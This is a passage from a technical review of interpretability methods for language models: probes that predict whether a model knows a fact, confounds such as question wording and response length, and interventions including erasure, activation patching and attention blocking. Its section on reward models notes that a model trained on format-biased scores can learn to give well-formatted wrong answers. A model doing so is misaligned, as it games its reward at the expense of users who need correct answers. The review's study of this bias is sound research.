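| Qwen 2.5 7B, activations | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, question text | 0.807 | 0.723 | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.584 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, activations | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, question text | 0.759 | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.568 | 0.573 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier does better than the activations for five of the six models, but on birth years and cities the activations do better for all six. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence, while the text classifier relies on features of the training questions that don't carry over.

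The activations might also transfer because they indicate how familiar a name is to the model. Familiarity would help with trivia, birth years and cities, but less with a question about who won a gymnastics event in 1948. Among Mistral 7B's correct birth years, Darwin's and Einstein's had the highest scores. Familiarity is closer to knowledge than topic is, because it depends on what the model learned, but a model can have learned a great deal about Einstein and still get his birth year wrong.

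The direction may also partly predict refusals, as Kazei's probe did. Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, which counted as incorrect, and those questions had the lowest scores.

Directions trained on GSM8K itself worked reasonably well on it, so the earlier failure on GSM8K doesn't mean that query activations hold no information about mathematics. The TriviaQA direction also transferred to simple arithmetic, with AUROCs of 0.782 to 0.858. So a direction that predicts whether a model can recall a fact seems to be little help in predicting whether it will solve a problem that takes several steps.

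Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on reasoning problems, including a set of mathematics competition problems with difficulty scores based on school students' results. With these scores, they could compare how well the activations predict a problem's difficulty for people with how well they predict the model's own success rate on it. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predictions put the problems in exactly the right order. GPT-OSS-20B can reason at three levels of effort.

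| Prediction | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, activations | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success, activations | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success, TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

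The activations predict what people find hard much better than they predict what the model will get right, so general difficulty is a serious confound for any probe at this position. But the activations carry more than general difficulty, because probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the human difficulty scores did.

Predictions of the model's success get worse as it reasons for longer. One plausible reason is that the outcome then depends more on text the model hasn't written yet. Another is that its success rate becomes harder to measure. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from only five attempts per problem, and a model that solves nearly everything will often score five out of five, so many problems get the same score and can't be ranked. The TF-IDF predictions decline by a similar proportion, so noise in the estimated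 success rates probably explains part of the drop.

Prompt length was a weak predictor, with correlations of at most 0.30. It was also weak in Di Cicco's experiment with code. The words of the prompt were sometimes much more informative. On coding problems, TF-IDF had an AUROC of 0.83, slightly better than the 0.81 from the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

### Which capabilities a query calls for

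The last query token is a natural place to look for what a query requires, because that doesn't depend on the response. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, sorted queries by three yes/no properties:

- whether answering needs information from an outside source;
- whether it needs calculation or comparison, or only looking something up;
- whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking.

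Researchers trained linear probes for each of three properties on 1,600 queries, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 920 new queries, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 94.0 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 to 86.0 percent for classifiers that saw only the text.

Wording could explain much of that success, so the researchers also made 220 queries with misleading wording. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a need to check live data, but the query already contains the requested number. The table shows the percentage correct on the property each query was designed to disguise.

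| Method | Outside source | Calculation | Change in the world | All 220 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B activations | 72.7 | 67.1 | 97.3 | 79.1 |
| Words and word pairs | 61.0 | 44.3 | 79.5 | 61.8 |
| Words and character strings | 64.9 | 44.3 | 76.7 | 62.3 |
| Sentence embeddings | 55.8 | 55.7 | 75.3 | 62.3 |

The activation probes hold up better than the text classifiers, which is good evidence that they use more than individual words. But they still depend partly on wording, since the share of queries for which the Llama probes got all three properties right fell from 94.0 to 60.5 percent. The property with the best score is also the one defined most closely by wording, because its labels depend on the literal verb. For example, "Find a hotel" doesn't count as changing anything, even if the user obviously wants to book one.

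The same models did worse when asked to classify the queries in words. Llama got all three properties right on 68.0 percent of the 920 queries. Choo and colleagues call this pattern "structured but silent", but some of the gap is probably because the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled examples and the prompt contained only four.

These labels describe the knowledge a query requires, not whether the model has it. Choo and colleagues count a fact as available without an outside source if a model could be expected to have learned it, and they use the same label for every model.

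### Forecasts of the response

Moving the probe to the last query token does not completely remove the effects of length and style, because the model's prompt activations already predict properties of its response. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* by training small neural networks on those activations to predict the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining itself, and whether its answer would be correct.

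All of these predictions beat chance in eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The networks also worked on other datasets for the same task, but less accurately. Predictions of length and story characters improved with model size within each of four model families, which ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models asked to estimate the length of their own responses did poorly, so the activations can contain a forecast that the model's stated estimate doesn't reflect.

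The length forecast may partly reflect the request, because a prompt that asks for an essay will usually get a long response. In these experiments, the model always picked the most probable next token, so the prompt determined the entire response. Length is still a confound, because a probe can use the expected length wherever it comes from.

In the earlier example with 200 answers, length alone predicted whether the model had the fact with an AUROC of 0.80. Suppose we can predict from the query activations whether an answer will be short or long, with 90 percent accuracy for both known and unknown answers. We would then predict "short" for 74 percent of known answers and 26 percent of unknown ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.74. Reading the activations before the response would therefore remove only a fifth of length's advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.50.

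When Dong and colleagues applied their networks at later points in the response, the forecasts became less accurate in the middle and more accurate again towards the end. The model might have encoded the same information differently in the middle, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Orgad and colleagues trained separate probes for each position and saw a similar dip in the signal of correctness.

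### What the question alone predicts

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the question. If a model is good at science but bad at history, a probe can use the topic to predict whether an answer is correct. Questions with two options provide another shortcut, because guessing gets half of them right. A third comes from answer keys that list only one of several correct answers. Many correct answers then count as wrong, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

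Seo and colleagues call their measure the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). A small embedding model with 22.7 million parameters turns the question into a vector, and a classifier uses the vector to predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. The embedding model has learned few facts, so the vector should mostly capture the question's topic and type. The AQE is the classifier's score, which they subtract from the score of a probe on Llama's activations at the start of the answer.

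They repeated the comparison after removing some shortcuts. For ParaRel (short factual questions) and Explain (questions with long answers), they tested on subjects that didn't appear in training, and for HotpotQA they left out questions with two options. The last column below is the probe's improvement over the AQE, as a share of the improvement needed to reach a perfect AUROC of 1.

| Questions | AQE | Probe | Difference | Share of the remaining distance |
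|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 35% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 | 30% |
| HotpotQA | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.122 | 39% |
| HotpotQA, without two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 | 40% |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 50% |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 | 17% |

The question alone is enough for an AUROC of 0.83 on ParaRel, so a probe that reaches 0.89 improves on it by only 0.06. The difference was also small for Llama 3 70B, at 0.029 on the original ParaRel.

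Seo and colleagues interpret the larger differences after removing shortcuts as greater use of information about the model. For ParaRel and HotpotQA, the increase could just be a ceiling effect. A probe can gain at most 0.17 over an AQE of 0.83, but 0.42 over one of 0.58. The probe's gain as a share of the possible gain hardly changed on either dataset. On Explain, that share fell sharply, so much of the original success there depended on familiar subjects.

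The remainder after subtracting the AQE isn't necessarily the model's awareness of its knowledge. A stronger text encoder could extract more information from the question, as the embeddings in *No Answer Needed* did when they outperformed the activations on TriviaQA. The AQE also contains some information about the model, because its classifier learns from Llama's successes and failures and can pick up which subjects Llama is good at. Subtracting one score from the other also has the weakness that conditional probing avoids.

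A simple output signal did about as well as the probe once the shortcuts were gone. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and measured how confident it was in the first token. On the new ParaRel subjects, this gave an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.703 for the activation probe.

### When to read the response tokens

Information at the query tokens can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families answer "yes" or "no" when judging short texts, for instance on whether they were grammatical or made sense. The instruction came before or after the text, or was replaced by four examples. Linear probes then predicted the correct judgement from either the average over the text's tokens or the output tokens.

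Across models, tasks and prompts, the accuracy of the output-token probes had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the accuracy of the models' answers. For probes on the text being judged, the correlation was −0.15. Changing the prompt shifted accuracy by at most 0.7 points for the text probes and 2.2 points for the output-token probes.

Waldis and colleagues also blocked attention to the instruction. When no later token could attend to it, the models answered less accurately and the output tokens carried less information about the correct judgement. Neither changed much when the block applied only to tokens in the text being judged. The instruction therefore seems to affect mainly how the model uses information it has already extracted from the text.

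The link between output tokens and behaviour may arise partly because a probe on the activation of the word "yes" or "no" can read the model's answer from the word itself. Such a probe would be about as accurate as the model. The output-token probes agreed with the models' answers most closely in early layers, which fits this explanation because activations there are still close to the input word. Probing one token earlier, before the model has the word as input, would show how much of the link remains.

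Still, query tokens can't show whether this particular answer about Steiger is right, whether a chain of reasoning has gone wrong, or which of two sampled answers is better. Those questions require activations from the response, and the exact answer token is usually a better choice than the end of the response or an average. Researchers should also run the answer through the model without its question, to check how much the answer's text reveals on its own. Query tokens are better for finding out what a question calls for, or what the model is likely to know before it starts to answer. Researchers should compare probes on query tokens with a strong classifier of the question's text and with a probe trained to predict the length of the response.

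## Interventions that remove or transplant information

We can't tell from a probe's score whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT-base, an older language model with about 110 million parameters. A linear probe on BERT's last layer could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1 percent accuracy, compared with 59.3 percent for always giving the more common answer. When they removed this information from the activations, BERT predicted words as well as before.

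In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations partway through a run, lets the model compute the rest from the changed values, and compares the output with that of an ordinary run. Nothing else differs between the runs, so the change must have caused any difference in the output.

### What each kind of direction predicts

Suppose a model knows that Rod Steiger won Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony and Paul Scofield at the 1967 one. A probe has found a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, but that direction could encode either the fact or the style of the answer. The model is instructed to name the 1968 winner in two words.

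| Intervention | If the direction carries the fact | If it carries the style |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the direction | Another name or none, in similar wording | Rod Steiger, in different wording |
| Copy its value from a run that answers the 1967 question in a full sentence | "Paul Scofield." | A full sentence naming Rod Steiger |
| Block attention to the tokens that supply it | Without "1968", another name in similar wording | Without the instruction to be brief, a longer answer naming Rod Steiger |

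The predictions about wording are less certain than those about the name. A model that loses the fact may hedge or refuse, so erasing knowledge can also make the answer longer.

A direction might also encode only whether the model knows the fact, not the name itself. Copying its value into the model's activations on a question it can't answer should then produce a confident wrong answer. A direction for confident style would give much the same result in this test.

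### Erasing a direction

In amnesic probing, researchers train a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations and remove the direction that the classifier uses. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the edited activation is

$$h'=h-(w^{\top}h)w.$$

They then train another classifier on what remains and repeat until no classifier does more than one percentage point better than always giving the most common label. Finally, they pass the edited activations to the rest of the model.

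Elazar and colleagues used two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, to measure the damage from removing directions regardless of what they encode. The other gave the property's true value back to the model and retrained the output layer, to check whether losing that property accounted for the damage.

The table shows some of their results, in percent. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its original accuracy was about 94 percent.

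| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The result for parts of speech is good evidence that BERT uses them, because erasing them does much more damage than removing random directions. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker, although Elazar and colleagues count these as important too. Erasing them removed 738 directions from BERT-base's 768-dimensional vectors, and removing any 738 leaves very little. When the word was hidden from BERT, erasure and random removal both left an accuracy of 4.7 percent.

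Hiding the word also changes the result for phrase starts. With the word hidden, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, while random removal lowered it to 57.5 percent, so the model may use phrase starts slightly when it has to guess.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with a single formula:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between the activations $X$ and the labels $Z$. The matrix $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ keeps only the directions in which the rescaled activations vary with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. This edit makes the smallest average squared change to the activations of any linear edit that leaves no covariance with the label.

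For a property with two values, and activations whose covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

$$r(x)=x-\delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\delta$ is the difference between the two groups' averages. After the edit, both groups have the same average.

In the earlier example with 200 answers, let the first number of each activation be 1 for short answers and −1 for long ones, and the second be 1 for known answers and −1 for unknown ones. Most short answers are known, so the short answers average (1, 0.6) and the long ones (−1, −0.6). Erasing length sets the first number to zero and subtracts 0.6 times its old value from the second:

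| Answers | Number of answers | Second number before | Second number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, short | 80 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Known, long | 20 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Unknown, short | 20 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Unknown, long | 80 | −1 | −0.4 |

Erasing length from the model's activations also weakens the knowledge signal, as regressing length out of a probe's input does. If the model then names the wrong actor, it may be because the knowledge signal is weaker, not because the model used length to find the name.

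Length can also still be identified after the edit. The short answers now have the values 0.4 and −1.6, and the long ones −0.4 and 1.6, so a nonlinear rule can identify the length of every answer. Even the sign of the number gives the right length for 160 of the 200. The guarantee in *LEACE* covers linear predictors judged by convex losses, such as the log loss in logistic regression, and a logistic regression would learn nothing about length here. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the averages are equal. The remaining number here has an AUROC of 0.64 for length, and the model's later layers, which are nonlinear, could use this remaining information.

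### Patching an activation into another run

To patch an activation, a researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves the vector at one token and layer. The researcher then runs the model on a target prompt, replaces the vector at a chosen token in the same layer with the saved one, and lets the later layers continue. Copying the whole vector transplants fact, style and position together. To transplant only the component along a direction $w$ of length 1, one uses

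$$h'_{\text{target}}=h_{\text{target}}+ww^{\top}(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{target}}).$$

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* patches vectors from written reasoning into the last prompt token of a run in which the model is told to give only the answer. Averaged over 25 tasks, 17 percent of the vectors produced the correct answer with Llama 3.1 8B, and 28 percent with Qwen 2.5 7B.

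For each question, the researchers averaged the vectors that worked and subtracted half the average of those that failed. They then turned the target vector to point in that direction without changing its size. Accuracy rose from 46 to 85 percent for Llama and from 52 to 86 percent for Qwen. Turning the target vector towards the average of the failed vectors instead lowered accuracy to 9 percent for Llama and 16 percent for Qwen. Both averages come from the same piece of reasoning, so its overall style can't easily explain the difference.

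But the researchers needed the correct answers to sort the vectors, so the directions may contain the answers. A single direction averaged over all questions in a task gave no improvement. The edit also changed the wording. With each question's own directions, the models wrote 19 tokens on average instead of about one, despite the instruction to give only the answer.

### The continent of a country and the request for it

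In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a fact from the request for it. They asked Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?"

They read and edited activations at the last prompt token. For each of Africa, Asia and Europe, they averaged the activations for two countries to measure the content. The differences between the three averages span a plane, and an activation's position in that plane shows which continent's average it is closest to.

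To find the request, they subtracted the activation for one country from that for another, such as China from Kenya. They then removed the part of this difference in the content plane and the part along a direction for choosing between listed items. They call the remainder a routing direction because it may determine which fact later layers retrieve.

In Qwen, they either deleted this component by moving the activation to the midpoint between the two countries, or reversed it by moving the activation to the other country's side. They compared each edit with eight random changes of the same size and counted only the damage beyond that caused by the most harmful of the eight. The table gives the results, with 95 percent intervals, for edits at layer 32 of 36 on 24 new pairs of countries. The two columns use different units.

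| Edit | Loss of preference for the correct continent | Shift of layer-36 content towards the wrong continent |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 2.4 (1.7 to 3.0) | 1,103 (−62 to 2,134) |
| Reverse | 7.2 (5.4 to 8.6) | 6,271 (3,408 to 8,771) |

Qwen still preferred the correct continent on all 96 questions after the direction was deleted. Reversing the direction changed its preference on 15 questions, and replacing the entire activation with the one for the other country changed it on all 96. So the direction can steer the model, but it isn't necessary for choosing the right continent. The direction identified the requested country at every layer, but editing it detectably affected the answer only from layer 28 onwards.

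In a second task, the prompt named two countries and asked about the first or the second. Deleting the content plane reduced the preference for the correct continent in late layers of all three models. Deleting a routing direction shared by all pairs had a smaller effect in later layers than in earlier ones. In Qwen, however, deleting a routing direction fitted to each pair still had a large effect in late layers (3.1, compared with −0.2 for the shared direction), so the model may still use the request after it has retrieved the fact. But the pair-specific deletions were also about five times as large, so either the direction or the size of the edit could explain the difference.

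Wei and colleagues then tested whether the content depends on wording. They fitted the shift from Africa to Asia on questions that asked for a noun and applied it to questions that asked for an adjective, such as "African", or an arbitrary code defined in the prompt, such as "dax". The shift moved the adjective answers towards the other continent in all three models, but it worked for only one of the 11 sets of codes that the models could use reliably.

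The choice of layer could explain both results. The researchers made the edit at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, 33 of 34 in Gemma and 28 of 28 in Llama, so Llama had no layers left to turn a new continent into a new code. The edit could only change the scores of the output words directly, and "Asia" and "Asian" may have similar output weights. Repeating the test in earlier layers would show whether the codes change when more layers follow the edit.

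These experiments also provide little evidence about style. The researchers compared the probabilities of two fixed answers and didn't let the model write freely, so they couldn't see whether an edit made the model hedge or write more.

### Blocking attention

Blocking attention stops one token from getting information directly from others. In each attention head, the researcher sets the weights from the later token to the chosen earlier tokens to zero. Cheang et al., Luo et al. and Waldis et al. used versions of this in the experiments described earlier. The information may still reach the later token indirectly if other tokens have already picked it up.

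Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, applied this method to questions with several answers, such as a request for three cities in China. The model needs knowledge to recall the cities and has to keep track of its own text to avoid repeating one. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on questions for which all three answers were correct.

For every layer $l$, head $i$ and blocked token $t$, they set

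$$p_t^{(l,i)}\leftarrow 0,$$

where $p$ is the attention weight from the last token to the blocked one. They then measured how strongly each MLP's output favoured each answer with and without the block.

Both models first favour all three cities, including any they have already written, and then suppress the written ones from about layer 28. Blocking attention to "China" weakened the MLPs' support for all three. Blocking attention to "Beijing" as the model was about to write the second city weakened the suppression of "Beijing" and slightly weakened the support for the cities not yet written. The earlier answers therefore help the model both to avoid repetition and to recall new cities, while the country mainly supports recall.

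Attention heads that often promote answers also tend to suppress them, so the two jobs aren't cleanly separated there either. This affects how knowledge can be read from lists, since a late layer may disfavour "Beijing" because the model has just written it, not because the model lacks the information that Beijing is in China.

The blocking results describe the MLP outputs, not the final answers. Yan and Jia measured the effect on the answers separately, by adding noise to the country or to earlier answers, then restoring individual activations. Restoring the most important activations raised the probability of the original answer by about 0.55 in both cases.

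### Switching off format features in a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score for how good the response is. Developers train it on preferences between responses and use its scores to train language models. If it scores well-formatted wrong answers above plain correct ones, a language model trained on those scores can learn to give well-formatted wrong answers.

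In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this bias in six reward models of 8 billion parameters. They had another model write 500 responses in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text, and then remove only the markup, so that the two versions of each response had the same words but different formats.

They ran both versions through a reward model and used sparse autoencoders to find features that were consistently more active with the markup. Most of the strongest candidates were in layers 1 to 3. They set the top ten to zero and had the model score responses using the edited activations. This method removes features to see whether the output changes, whereas Ma and colleagues inserted reasoning words to see which features activated.

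For comparison, Sun and colleagues also subtracted the average activation difference between formatted and plain responses. The table shows the percentage of response pairs in which the better response got the higher score, averaged over the six models.

| Which response has more formatting | Original model | Ten features off | Average difference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better one | 88.1 | 83.0 | 41.7 |
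| Neither | 74.2 | 73.1 | 52.1 |
| The worse one | 46.2 | 53.5 | 60.8 |

Switching off the features helps when formatting favours the worse response, and does little harm when both responses have the same format. Most of the bias remains, although Sun and colleagues describe the intervention as eliminating format-based differences. The gap between the top and bottom rows falls from 41.9 to 29.5 points, and would be zero if formatting no longer mattered.

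Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results of subtraction to format and quality being mixed together in the activations. Another cause may be that they subtracted the same vector from both formatted and plain responses, which doesn't remove the difference between them and can push the plain ones outside the model's normal range. Two of the six models ended up strongly preferring the plainer response.

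The result shows how to remove a style signal but doesn't concern factual knowledge. The reward model doesn't write answers, and the researchers never edited a feature for a fact. They tested the method on chat, mathematics, code and safety, where preferring the better response may not require recalling a fact. To apply the method to a correctness probe, one could switch off the format features in a language model as it reads "Rod Steiger" and "Paul Newman", each with and without bold. The probe should stop responding to the bold but still score Steiger higher.

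### When an edit has no effect, or too much

An edit may have no effect because the model can get the same information elsewhere. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg found several equivalent paths by which a model can compute the same fact, though it is unclear whether the model uses all of them in an ordinary run. When Yan and Jia stopped the last token from attending to itself, the MLPs in the final layers promoted the answers more strongly, which is also a sign of compensation.

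*LEACE* proposes erasing the information at every layer, which makes it harder for later layers to restore it. Wei and colleagues tried this with Qwen's shared routing direction. Deleting it at each layer from 32 to 36 reduced the preference for the correct continent by only 0.21 percent more than deleting it once, so recovery in later layers doesn't explain why that direction had so little effect.

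An edit can also do damage because it produces an activation that the model never otherwise computes. Patching and adding a vector can both change the activation's size, which is why *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* only rotates the activation. An activation of normal size may still combine its components in an unnatural way. For example, the midpoint between the activations for Kenya and China may not correspond to any country.

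Random edits of the same size are a useful but weak control, because most random directions probably have little effect on the model. Wei and colleagues also used a stricter control in Qwen, fitting directions to nine deliberately wrong labellings of the same examples. Averaged over two layers, deleting the true shared direction did more damage than deleting any of these nine.

Erasing a direction can have an effect that passes these controls even if the direction isn't specific to knowledge. Erasing part-of-speech information, which isn't a fact about the world, lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points. A model without information about whether a noun or a verb comes next may fail to write "Steiger" even though it still encodes who won. Before calling a direction knowledge of the 1968 winner, a researcher should check that erasing it changes the name but not the grammar, the format or the answers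 to unrelated questions.
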